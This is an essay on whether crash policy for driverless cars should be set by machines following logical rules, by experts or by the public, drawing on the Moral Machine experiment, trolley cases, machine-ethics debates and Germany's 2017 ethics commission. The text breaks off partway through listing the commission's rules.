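# Who should decide what a driverless car does in a crash: logical rules, experts or the public

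## Crash policy for driverless cars and the question of who should set it

A driverless car is a car that software steers, accelerates and brakes with no human at the wheel. Its makers have to decide in advance how the software will act when a collision is coming and no manoeuvre keeps everyone safe. The car's crash policy is the set of rules or weights that determines how it spreads risk among people in such cases. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a car whose brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its own three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

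One view is that machines should use logic alone to decide what a driverless car does in a crash, because members of the public are too emotional and too little trained to make that decision. This view appears to have no canonical statement in print, so anyone who wants to examine it must piece it together from similar published arguments.

### What the claim contains

The answer combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that lay people, meaning people with no professional training in ethics or in the technology at issue, do not know enough or reason well enough to judge. The second is that feeling disqualifies their judgement. The third is that the car should follow purely logical rules, meaning explicit rules that yield a verdict from stated facts by valid inference or calculation, with no appeal to feeling.

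If lay people lack competence, they may simply lack knowledge of braking distances and injury statistics, which even a calm person can be ignorant of. The remedy would then be better information or a panel of engineers. If the problem is instead that emotion distorts moral judgement, the same applies to ethicists and engineers, unless their training somehow shields them. Someone can also want cars to follow strict rules while trusting the public to choose the rules. Awad and colleagues hope for roughly this arrangement, in which a community works out what it believes to be right and machines then follow those preferences more reliably than humans do.

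That combination leaves a gap in the original answer, because a machine that follows rules still needs someone to choose them. A rule that minimises deaths does not settle the brake-failure crash, since three people die either way. The pedestrians die under a rule that favours people who obey the law, a rule that saves the most years of life, or a rule that forbids swerving. The passengers die under a rule that those who travel in a dangerous machine should bear its dangers. All of these are logical rules, and software could apply any of them without feeling, but on the face of it, logic gives no reason to prefer one over the rest. A person or an institution has to choose, and may choose well or badly. The decision-maker also needs legitimacy, the right to impose a decision on others. An ethicist might find the best rule and still have no right to impose it on everyone who crosses a road.

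### The trolley problem, and why a policy differs from a reflex

Philosophers were discussing choices like this one decades before anyone could build a driverless car. The standard example is the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe its most common version, the switch case, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. A trolley is heading toward five people and cannot stop in time. Pulling a lever would divert it onto another track, where it would kill one person who was otherwise safe. The question is whether pulling the lever is acceptable, or even obligatory.

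In the footbridge case, which the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added later, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path, so that his body stops it. Many people who would pull the lever refuse to push, although both acts trade one life for five. A rule that only counts deaths treats the two cases alike. Researchers in moral psychology have long disagreed about whether the refusal reflects a moral insight or a burst of feeling that should carry no weight, and this disagreement bears directly on the charge that the public is too emotional.

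Writers on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act in line with moral standards, usually class such cases as moral dilemmas, meaning choices in which every option does something there is strong moral reason not to do. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, objects that Foot's tram case is not strictly a dilemma and that she never designed it as one. He has a point about its purpose. Foot took it that the driver of a runaway tram should steer towards one person rather than five, and asked why it would be wrong for a judge to frame an innocent man to save five others from a mob. She wanted to explain why these two verdicts, which already seemed fairly clear, differ. Other people later used trolley cases as opinion polls, and then as models for car software.

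Moving from trolleys to cars also changes who chooses and when. A human driver whose brakes fail has perhaps a second to react. Whatever she does is closer to a reflex than a decision, and few people would blame her for turning the wheel the wrong way. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who survive a crash may never have realised they were in a dilemma, and drivers who die cannot report one. The people who write a crash policy have months to decide and can consult whomever they like. Their choice governs every car that runs the software, in crashes among people whom nobody can yet name. It is therefore reasonable to demand that they give reasons for their policy, even if we excuse a driver's reflex.

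People set a crash policy while sitting safely at a desk or a screen and imagining the crash, not while panicking at the wheel. The complaint about emotion can therefore only be that it harms their judgement in that setting.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is the largest attempt to find out what people want from a crash policy. A team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened it in June 2016 as a game-like website that showed visitors pictures of unavoidable crashes and asked what the self-driving car should do. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages.

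Each dilemma set two groups of one to five characters against each other, and the visitor clicked on the preferred outcome. The team drew the groups from a stock of twenty characters, which included a baby in a stroller, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had thirteen dilemmas, one of which was entirely random. The other twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species, number of characters, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. In every dilemma the software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether a group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

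Awad and colleagues calculate in their supplementary information that the six main attributes allow 1,421,927 distinct dilemmas. The other three attributes multiply that number by 18 (two arrangements of swerving, three of passengers and pedestrians, three of legality), for a total of 25,594,686.

The team varied the scenarios at random because one can learn very little from a single answer. A visitor who lets the elderly pedestrians die in the brake-failure crash may be thinking of their age, the red signal or the passengers, or may just dislike swerving. Across millions of answers, elderly characters also appear inside the car, crossing on green or in the path of a swerve, so the team could separate the effect of age from these other effects. It could then compute an average effect for each attribute. This is the probability that visitors spared a group with one value of the attribute,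 minus the probability that they spared a group with the opposite value, averaged over the other attributes.

For age, that difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. In every age dilemma, visitors had to spare either a younger group or an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the probability of sparing the younger group is (1 + 0.49) / 2, or about 75%. The smallest effect was a difference of 0.06 in favour of letting the car stay on course, and the same calculation gives a split of 53 to 47.

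| Attribute | Whom or what visitors favoured | Size of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | One of the three strongest |
| Number | More lives over fewer | One of the three strongest |
| Age | The young over the elderly | 0.49, one of the three strongest |
| Law | Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Moderate |
| Social status | Executives over homeless people | Weaker but clear |
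| Fitness | Athletes over large people | Weaker but clear |
| Gender | Women over men | Weaker but clear |
| Place | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

A separate calculation compared single characters with an ordinary adult man or woman. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher, and the four characters visitors spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The preference for the young is especially awkward for policymakers because the ethics commission that drew up Germany's guidelines for automated driving in 2017 rejected any distinction by age.

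Visitors' average preferences were very similar whether a dilemma appeared first or thirteenth in a session, so the site shows little sign of an order effect, a change in judgement caused only by the sequence of cases. The team also analysed 492,921 visitors who answered a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men and women both favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly. Visitors with a graduate degree leaned the same way as those who had stopped at high school, but general schooling is a poor stand-in for training in ethics, so this comparison cannot show whether ethicists would judge differently.

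Countries differed more than individuals did. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put each country's nine effects on a common scale, and grouped the countries by similarity. Three clusters emerged:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries of Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox background.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
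- A Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some territories that France once governed.

Visitors from the Eastern cluster favoured sparing the young much less than others did, and those from the Southern cluster favoured it much more. The Southern cluster also stood out for a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Visitors from richer countries and from countries with stronger legal institutions tended to be less inclined to spare jaywalkers.

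These clusters can suggest more conflict than the data support, because a common scale shows how far a country is from the average but not whether its preference is above or below zero. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which reuses the country figures to test robots run by language models, gives Japan's preference for sparing the larger group as 0.374, the weakest of all 130 countries. By the arithmetic above, Japanese visitors still chose the larger group more than two times in three.

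The obvious weakness is the sample, which was not random. People took part because they had heard of the site and were curious. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women. When the team reweighted the American answers to match the age, gender, income and education of the American population, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for any other differences between people who seek out a game about fatal crashes and everyone else. Critics have also attacked the method itself, and the game's makers write in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that policymakers should not translate the answers directly into policy.

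### Whether real cars meet such choices

Driverless cars are now ordinary traffic in parts of California and China, but even there they are not yet trusted everywhere. Luiza Hatlestad, a San Diego transport campaigner who opposes their spread, reports in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026) that California barred the driverless-taxi company Waymo from every freeway in the state in November 2026, after its cars drove into an active construction closure. Waymo's cars are also on London streets. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric*, describes a collision between one of them and a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in June 2026.

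None of these incidents looks much like a trolley problem, and some engineers think none ever will. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, says the car that must choose who lives and who dies is a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He argues that a driverless car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. This intuition is reasonable, and Bonnefon and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own scenarios. They ask why a competent car would approach a crossing too fast to stop, and accept that the question is fair.

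In practice, however, careful driving prevents only the dilemmas that careless driving would create. Brakes can still fail, and other people can still drive into the car's path. Awad and colleagues add that the frequency of such dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, and that society must agree on how to resolve them however rare they are. But if they were rare enough, a rule for them would be of almost no use, and the effort would be better spent on improving brakes.

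The better reply is that ordinary manoeuvres, and not just dramatic crashes, shift risk from one person to another. A car that overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road can leave her more room by moving closer to the oncoming traffic, which lowers her risk and raises that of its own passengers. The difference is tiny on any single trip, but it adds up when software repeats the manoeuvre across a whole fleet. Bonnefon and colleagues ask their readers to imagine two cars, using invented figures. In accidents involving the first, two pedestrians die for every passenger who dies, and in accidents involving the second, seven do. They ask whether society would accept the gap, whether buyers would flock to the second car because it looks safer for passengers, and whether regulators should step in. Many regulators have already banned bull bars, the rigid metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, because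 they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles. On this reading, the trolley-style dilemma is a model of the trade-off and should be taken "seriously without being taken literally".

The reply works, so crash policy covers far more than the last second before an impact. But the pattern would take a long time to appear in the casualty figures. Suppose one of the two cars had been involved in the deaths of 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians, and the other in the deaths of 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, each model would have to drive about two billion miles to reach 24 deaths, and further if it were safer than a human driver. Waymo's cars, by Hatlestad's figures, covered 121 million miles in California in 18 months. Anyone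 who wants a say over how a car divides risk would therefore have to examine the weights in its software, or its behaviour in simulated crashes and near misses, long before there were enough deaths to show the pattern.

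## The case for machines that decide by logic alone

Since the view has no standard text, its strongest form has to come from what people have written about robots in war, in care homes and on the road. Put together, their claims yield this argument:

1. A crash policy should be impartial and consistent. It should give everyone's safety the same weight and treat like cases alike.
2. Fear, favouritism and self-interest prevent people from deciding impartially and consistently.
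3. A machine that runs explicit rules has no fear, no favourites and no interests of its own.
4. Therefore a machine that runs explicit rules should decide what a driverless car does in a crash.

The argument is attractive because human drivers do badly by this standard. A driver who swerves towards a stranger to avoid a neighbour is following a preference that few people would dare to write into law. Software with no information about who is a neighbour cannot act on that preference.

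The argument is not valid as it stands, though, because its conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. A car that always swerved left would be fearless, impartial and consistent, but nobody should allow it on the road. The argument therefore also needs the premises that the machine's rules are good and that anything without fear or favourites is impartial. The latter is false, because software that has neither can still apply a rule that protects passengers no matter how much it harms pedestrians, or one that spares executives before homeless people.

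The argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "decide". A machine decides by applying rules it already has, but the conclusion seems to imply that it would also choose those rules. Nothing in the premises supports that, and people who decide badly in the second before a crash may still write good policies.

### Fear and anger

War provides the fullest evidence that emotion makes people behave worse than machines would. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose research the US Army has supported, thinks armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he gives six reasons, three of which concern the human mind under stress. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target. Its designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgement. It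 also need not fit new information to existing beliefs, as people tend to do under stress. Arkin thinks this tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His other reasons are that robots could have better sensors, use information faster and report crimes by either side.

He relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians, by damaging property needlessly or by hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Troops who had seen heavy combat or had signs of a mental health problem were also more likely to have done so, by a similar margin, so it is unclear from the survey how much of the mistreatment anger caused. More than a quarter of the troops had also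 faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having received ethical training, and this failing has little to do with anger.

Arkin's own claim is more cautious than the argument for logic alone. He does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, and he lists daunting remaining problems, such as telling combatants from civilians. He also wants machines to have some form of emotion. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he describes military software that includes a mathematical model of guilt. When an attack does unexpectedly heavy damage, the model changes the robot's behaviour so that this is less likely to happen again. He has tried this in simulation, and he hopes to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that look after children and old people. A model of guilt need not involve any feeling, but Arkin clearly thinks that some emotions are morally useful.

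Arkin's best point also applies poorly to cars. An armed robot can sacrifice itself because nobody is inside it. A driverless car usually carries people, and a crash policy has to settle whether the car should sacrifice them. Arkin also wants the robot to enforce international humanitarian law, which people negotiated and wrote down. No comparable treaty sets out whom a car should hit. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner say they aim to ensure that robots adhere to moral standards, "however defined", which leaves the choice of standards to somebody else.

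### Favouritism and self-interest

Favouritism is a better reason than fear to let machines decide by logic, because it can affect a committee as easily as a driver, while fear fades once people leave the battlefield or the road. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight writers on machine ethics to the same critics. Two of them, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, argue that humans evolved to favour themselves and their own group, which often leads them to act unethically. Designers can build machines without this bias, they say, and so could teach them to behave more ethically than most people do. The Andersons also regard emotion as a weakness when it carries people away from their principles. But they accept that moral action requires sensitivity to suffering, and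 they suggest that a machine might take suffering into account without feeling anything.

The Andersons' software learns a moral principle from cases in which specialists in applied ethics find the right action clear, rather than working out morality from logic. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes how they borrowed this approach from the American philosopher John Rawls. They generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the result on further cases, and repeat the process until the principle agrees with intuition.

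The Andersons also hold that a machine should not operate autonomously in a domain where there is no consensus about what it ought to do. This is a problem for anyone who cites them in favour of logical crash policies, because they acknowledge that lay people, and in some cases ethicists, disagree about extreme dilemmas. The brake-failure crash looks like one of these, and a car cannot hand the choice to a human in the half-second available. By the Andersons' principle, people would therefore have to agree on a crash policy before the cars could drive themselves.

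The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, makes the bolder claim that artificial agents could have what Immanuel Kant called a holy will, one that follows the moral law without temptation. In his view, humans fail morally because they are tempted by self-importance, nepotism and loyalty to their group, not because they don't know the norms. This is a good reason to let machines carry out norms. But if people already know the norms, it is also a reason to trust them to state the norms when temptation is weak.

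However, people who write a car's rules at a desk can still face strong temptation. A carmaker earns its money from the people inside the car, so its software could protect them at everyone else's expense, even if no engineer felt afraid while writing it. The rules would then serve the company's interests, even though the machine has none of its own.

### Whether asking the public costs lives

In 2016, three of the Moral Machine's makers reported that people tend to approve of cars that minimise deaths but have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect their passengers. They warned that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might put buyers off driverless cars, and that the delay in adoption could cause more deaths than the law prevented.

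Heidi Furey and Scott Hill, both philosophers, blame the Moral Machine itself for much of this problem. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that it shows people too narrow a range of cases. They offer three others:

- In a version of the footbridge case, most philosophers and most other people think it wrong to push the man.
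- A trolley is heading for five strangers, and a lever would send it towards your own four children. Most people think you may leave the lever alone.
- A driverless car must hit one of two vehicles, and only one of the drivers is wearing a seat belt. A car that maximised the number of survivors would hit the driver with the belt, who is more likely to live, and so would penalise caution.

If these verdicts are right, the morally best car is not simply the one that saves the most lives, and people might happily buy it. Furey and Hill add that human error causes most accidents today, so even if driverless cars made the wrong choice in every trolley-style crash, they would save far more people than those mistakes would kill. A project that makes the public dwell on such crashes therefore creates needless resistance to driverless cars, which leads to needless deaths.

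The point about delay is powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and that a poor crash policy would cause 10 extra. If perfecting the policy delayed the cars by a year, 10,000 people would die who could have been saved, and the better policy would take a thousand years to save that many lives. So if the cars really are much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to keep them off the road until everyone agrees about trolley problems. But regulators can consult the public while the cars are on the road, and carmakers can then change the software. These figures are also no reason to prefer a policy chosen by logic, since any tolerable policy would do for the first year.

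Furey and Hill have less evidence that the Moral Machine delayed anything. They mention its prominence in Google searches and a surge of attention around 2016, but they give no sales figures and don't compare buyers' attitudes before and after. They also exaggerate how narrow it is. Its visitors favoured lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, which is close to the intuition behind the seat-belt case. Their complaint that the project ignores the order of the cases is weak, because visitors' average preferences hardly changed between the start and end of a session. A better objection is that its pictures are ambiguous. When relatives of one of the two philosophers took part, they reached different verdicts because some thought a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor and others thought it was a patient.

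Nothing in the article supports letting machines decide by logic alone or excluding the public. Furey and Hill reject the one simple rule proposed, to save as many lives as possible, and recommend an "ugly disjunctive rule", a list of different instructions for different kinds of case. They base their verdicts on intuitions they believe philosophers and ordinary people share. Their case of the four children also counts against impartiality, the first premise of the argument. It is doubtful that this case applies to cars, because a parent at a lever may favour her own children, while a company that writes one rule for a whole fleet sets it for everybody's children.

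### Rules that people can inspect and test

Explicit rules have other advantages, whatever one thinks of emotion. If a car's software gives a passenger's life three times the weight of a pedestrian's, an inspector can find that number and demand a reason for it, which nobody can do with a driver's instincts. Engineers can also run the same simulated crash thousands of times, changing only the pedestrian's age, to see whether the car behaves differently. Once they are satisfied, they can install the same rules in every car, so that a pedestrian's chances do not depend on who is driving.

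Ben Byford, who contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, makes a modest version of this claim. He thinks decision trees, hard-coded rules and simulations of past behaviour can begin to make a simple robot transparent. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist who also contributed, wants robots that can explain themselves in plain language, so that an elderly woman could ask her care robot what it would do if she fell.

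These advantages have limits. Software that has learned its behaviour from examples may contain no single number for an inspector to find. Equal weights will not protect people equally if the car's sensors detect some of them less reliably than others. Uniformity also means that one mistake can affect an entire fleet. Winfield reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code, which was easy because a few lines held the robot's ethical rules. He considers such machines unusually vulnerable to hackers because tampering with those rules could be so dangerous.

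Speed is another advantage. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, imagine a driver and a driverless car that must each either swerve into a tree, killing the person inside, or carry on and kill a child. The driver can only act on instinct, while the car may have time to take moral considerations into account, so they infer that the car could act morally better than the driver. The comparison seems right, but the car can use that time well only because people have already decided what it should consider and how much each thing should count. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should decide this.

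### Whether a machine would reason better about morality

All these writers are answering two critics, the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they examine the claim that a machine would be a better moral reasoner than a human because it would be impartial, unemotional, consistent and never tired. They trace the claim to enthusiasts such as the computer scientist James Gips, who suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as flawlessly as a saint. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in 2001 and proposed that humans, who he thought were genetically hardwired to be immoral, should leave the planet to better machines.

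Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody can call a machine better without a standard to judge it by. In their view, this requires objective moral truths that humans can know, and philosophers dispute whether such truths exist and whether anyone could know them. Consistency is a benefit only if the truths are known in advance, because otherwise a machine may make the same mistake every time. They give the example of a car that drives off a cliff and kills its one passenger to save five people in another car. Not everyone would agree that this was the right outcome, and the car's perfect reliability would not reassure those who disagreed.

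The demand for objective truth is too strict. Formosa and Ryan reply that weighing moral considerations before a life-and-death choice is better than acting on instinct, and that one can believe this without believing in objective moral truths. Rosas points out that most people already accept human rights and democratic law, which is enough agreement to start from. Erica Neely, a philosopher who also contributed to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, adds that humans have never waited for ethicists to settle on a theory before acting. These replies work where people agree, but they do not help much with the car on the cliff, where people disagree, and the point about consistency still stands in that case.

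Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that emotion may be a necessary part of moral judgement. If it is, an unemotional machine would be a worse judge, and they see no prospect of machines with real emotions. Formosa and Ryan respond that emotions may be useful shortcuts for humans without being essential to good decisions in general. They mention Arkin's model of guilt as a way to get the benefit without the feeling. This reply is plausible for a machine that applies a policy, since it can brake for a child without caring about her, but less convincing for whoever writes the policy and has to judge how bad it is for a child to die. In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Gogoshin (2023) attributes to him the related view that ethics is more personal and in many ways more subjective than people who work on machine ethics usually acknowledge.

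The last objection Formosa and Ryan consider is that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. They take this seriously but think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just to stay in practice. The worry is slight for crashes, since hardly anyone has practice in choosing whom to hit. It matters more for policy, because a society that stopped arguing about how to share out risk might well get worse at it.

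Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather engineers built safe machines and stopped calling them moral. But driverless cars would still need a crash policy because, as Formosa and Ryan observe, when a car can protect one person only by endangering another, somebody has to decide whose safety matters more.

### Carrying out a policy and setting one

Most of these arguments concern how a machine should carry out a policy, while the complaint about the public concerns who should set it. Two claims need to be kept apart:

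- Machines should carry out a crash policy without emotion.
- People should set the crash policy without emotion.

Someone can consistently want a driverless car's software to be unemotional and still want emotion to inform the choice of its rules. Suppose cars have killed several children in a town. Out of grief and compassion, the residents demand that driverless cars accept more risk to their own passengers in order to spare children on foot. The council agrees, and the software applies the new rule without emotion. One can approve of the software because it does not panic and still think the residents' feelings made them notice how much the children's lives mattered. The residents may have been mistaken, but the merits of unemotional software do not show that they were.

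A system of roughly this kind already exists. Furey and Hill cite an algorithm that members of the Moral Machine team built from the answers of 1.3 million visitors. It uses those visitors' preferences to compute a verdict on a new dilemma. The computation involves no emotion, even if the visitors felt strongly when they answered.

The second claim follows from the first only if emotion distorts calm judgement about a policy much as it distorts a reaction to danger. Some philosophers and psychologists defend a premise like this with brain-imaging studies and arguments that certain intuitions are unreliable products of evolution. Arkin's evidence does not establish it, because the angry soldiers he describes were in a war zone. Even if the premise were true, it would not follow that a machine should set the policy, since a calm person could do it.

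The Andersons' point about favouritism is stronger, because people can favour themselves just as easily when they are calm. But the remedy they mention does not require anyone to stop feeling. They compare their approach to Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Someone who did not know whether she would be the passenger, the cyclist or the child at the kerb could not tilt a crash policy in her own favour, but she could still be afraid of being hit and feel sorry for anyone who was.

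## The case for leaving crash policy to experts

If people have to choose a driverless car's rules, there is an obvious case for leaving the choice to experts. The complaint that the public is untrained is a better argument for experts than for letting machines decide, because the usual remedy for a lack of training is to ask someone who is trained.

According to the argument from competence, a committee of experts should set crash policy because it can learn the facts and draw the moral distinctions that a good policy depends on. The facts take months to learn, and most people have never had to draw the distinctions. On this argument, the committee can also throw out those public preferences that are plainly unjust.

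The Moral Machine's makers give a version of this argument in their Behavioral Scientist article before qualifying it. They write that regulators are responsible for researching the facts behind a decision, and that in an ideal world their decisions would be the most just. The point about facts is hard to dispute, because writing a crash policy requires knowing how likely a cyclist is to survive a side impact at a given speed, how often the sensors miss a pushchair, and what the lorry behind will do if the car brakes hard. Visitors to the Moral Machine didn't need these facts because the pictures showed them who would die. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Aimee van Wynsberghe calls this certainty about outcomes a fatal shortcoming of the experiment.

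Visitors also expressed unjust preferences. They tended to spare executives before homeless people, and Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, complains in the same article that they put dogs ahead of criminals. A country that gave homeless people less protection from cars because the majority cared less about them would seriously wrong them. But this is a reason to limit what anyone may put into a crash policy, and a constitution or an equality law could impose that limit on both voters and experts.

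In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the American philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decision-makers. He imagines juries that ignore the evidence, reason about it absurdly or convict out of prejudice. A defendant convicted by any of these juries has a just complaint, even if he is guilty. Brennan holds electorates to the same standard. He presumes it unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or in bad faith.

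This principle seems to apply to crash policy, which changes the risk of death for pedestrians who never agreed to it. If the Moral Machine's averages became law, a homeless man could complain much as the defendant does. However, the principle rules out bad decision-makers without establishing who should decide instead. It counts against an engineer who has never thought about fairness and a carmaker that acts in bad faith, as well as an ignorant electorate. It also leaves room for lay people who have had time to study the question, as jurors are supposed to have. Defenders of democracy add that citizens may be entitled to a say in decisions that others would make better.

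### What training in ethics provides

The case for experts also needs people who are better than most at moral questions, because knowing a car's braking distance does not tell anyone how to weigh a passenger against a pedestrian. *Moral Experts* (1972), by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, is a classic defence of the idea that such people exist. In a later lecture at Oxford, Singer (2024) recalls that he was arguing against the prevailing view among philosophers, which he quotes from C. D. Broad, that telling people what they ought to do is not part of a moral philosopher's job.

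Singer first answers the reasons people gave for this modesty. One was that moral judgements merely express emotion, which would make everyone's as good as anyone else's, but he thinks few philosophers still held such a crude theory. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave another reason. He argued that knowing right from wrong consists largely in caring about it, that nobody forgets the difference, and that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replies that honesty is easy unless it conflicts with something else. Someone overpaid by a rich man, for example, might wonder whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief. Caring about what is right does not settle the question, and many people who meant well have been misguided.

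A good person therefore has to think, and Singer describes what this involves for someone who wonders whether to eat meat. She needs facts about animal suffering, farming methods, human health and the world's food supply. She has to select the relevant facts, combine them with her moral views, and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat, none of which is easy. Singer concludes that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to gather information and think, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than a person who has neither.

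Patrick Lin, an American philosopher quoted by Scientific American, extends the seat-belt objection to cyclists, since a car that simply maximised survivors would aim at the cyclist wearing a helmet rather than the one without. Lin also points out that many moral philosophers consider killing worse than letting die, so they distinguish more sharply between swerving and staying on course than the Moral Machine's visitors did. He accepts that this distinction has limits, for example when staying on course would kill ten people and swerving would kill one. Someone who has studied such cases for years is likely to think of these complications sooner than a visitor judging thirteen pictures.

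But Singer's conclusion rests on several advantages, and a government could give lay people most of them (time, information and warnings about bias) by paying for a few weekends and some briefings. Only familiarity with moral concepts and arguments takes years to acquire, and Singer gives no evidence of how much it adds. His claim is a reasonable expectation, and psychologists have since tested it by giving philosophers and other people the same dilemmas.

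### Archard's denial and Gordon's reply

In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, David Archard (2011) notes that philosophers sit on bioethics committees and regulatory bodies, which suggests that they have moral expertise. He denies that they do, but he rejects four familiar reasons for denying it: that philosophers disagree wildly, that nobody can identify the experts, that morality isn't objective, and that ordinary people ignore moral advice. He is right not to rest much on disagreement, because economists and doctors also disagree about hard cases and still know more than the rest of us.

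Archard's own argument is that modern moral philosophers ultimately base even their developed theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already understand and live by. A philosopher who claimed to know better than the public would therefore be claiming to know better than the evidence on which her theory rests. The Andersons' software is an example of this dependence, because it generalises from cases in which ethicists already find the right answer clear.

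Gordon (2014) claims to refute this main argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, and the argument does leave room for objection. A grammarian starts from sentences that ordinary speakers accept, but she can still find rules that none of them could state and point out where a speaker has broken one. Similarly, a philosopher might start from the common beliefs that everyone's life matters equally and that nobody should suffer for taking precautions, and work out that a car which maximises the number of survivors violates the second. Most people would accept her conclusion once they saw it, but they might not have reached it themselves. Archard allows for something like this, since he grants that philosophers may have a limited expertise in developing a full set of moral judgements.

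This limited expertise helps when the public's precepts imply an answer that the public has overlooked, but it helps less when those precepts conflict. They conflict in the brake-failure crash, where the passengers include a boy and the pedestrians are elderly and crossing illegally. A philosopher can set out the conflict clearly, but if common sense is the final authority, she has nothing else to consult about which precept should give way.

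### Accepting moral conclusions on another's word

Even if moral experts exist, it may be wrong to defer to them. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the British philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but begins to doubt whether she should eat it. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Something seems to be missing here, though it wouldn't be if Eleanor had asked about a train time. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She may know that eating meat is wrong, but she cannot explain why or work out what follows for eggs and leather.

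The worry applies less to a committee than to Eleanor's friend, because a committee can publish its reasons, and citizens who read them may come to understand the policy and not just accept it. People also obey many traffic rules without having worked out the ethics of each one. But it is unreasonable to ask them to treat a verdict given without reasons as settled just because a professor reached it.

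Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) complain that the whole debate confuses expertise with authority, so that people mistake an argument about who knows best for one about legitimacy. Archard reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the values of autonomy and democracy give philosophers a reason not to want other people to defer to them.

### The German ethics commission

Germany came closest to handing the question to experts. Its transport minister appointed an ethics commission to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". The commission first met on 30 September 2016 and published 20 rules the following June. Its report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) lists 14 members, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included lawyers, a computer scientist, a Catholic bishop, executives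 from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national motoring club and the federation of consumer organisations. Only one member, Christoph Lütge of the Technical University of Munich, held a chair with "ethics" in its title.

The commission was therefore a mixture of specialists and interest groups rather than a panel of moral experts in Singer's sense. Two of its members worked for companies that would have to follow the rules. The members split into five working groups, held five plenary meetings, heard outside experts for a day and test-drove experimental cars. They mention no survey or public hearing in their account of the procedure. Rule 12 entitles the public to information about the technology but not to a vote on it.

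Most of the rules have little to do with dilemmas. They cover liability, hacking, data, the handover between car and driver, and driving lessons. The commission would allow automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human driving, and wants designers to prevent critical situations from arising at all. For crashes that still happen, the important rules are 7, 8 and 9:

- Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.
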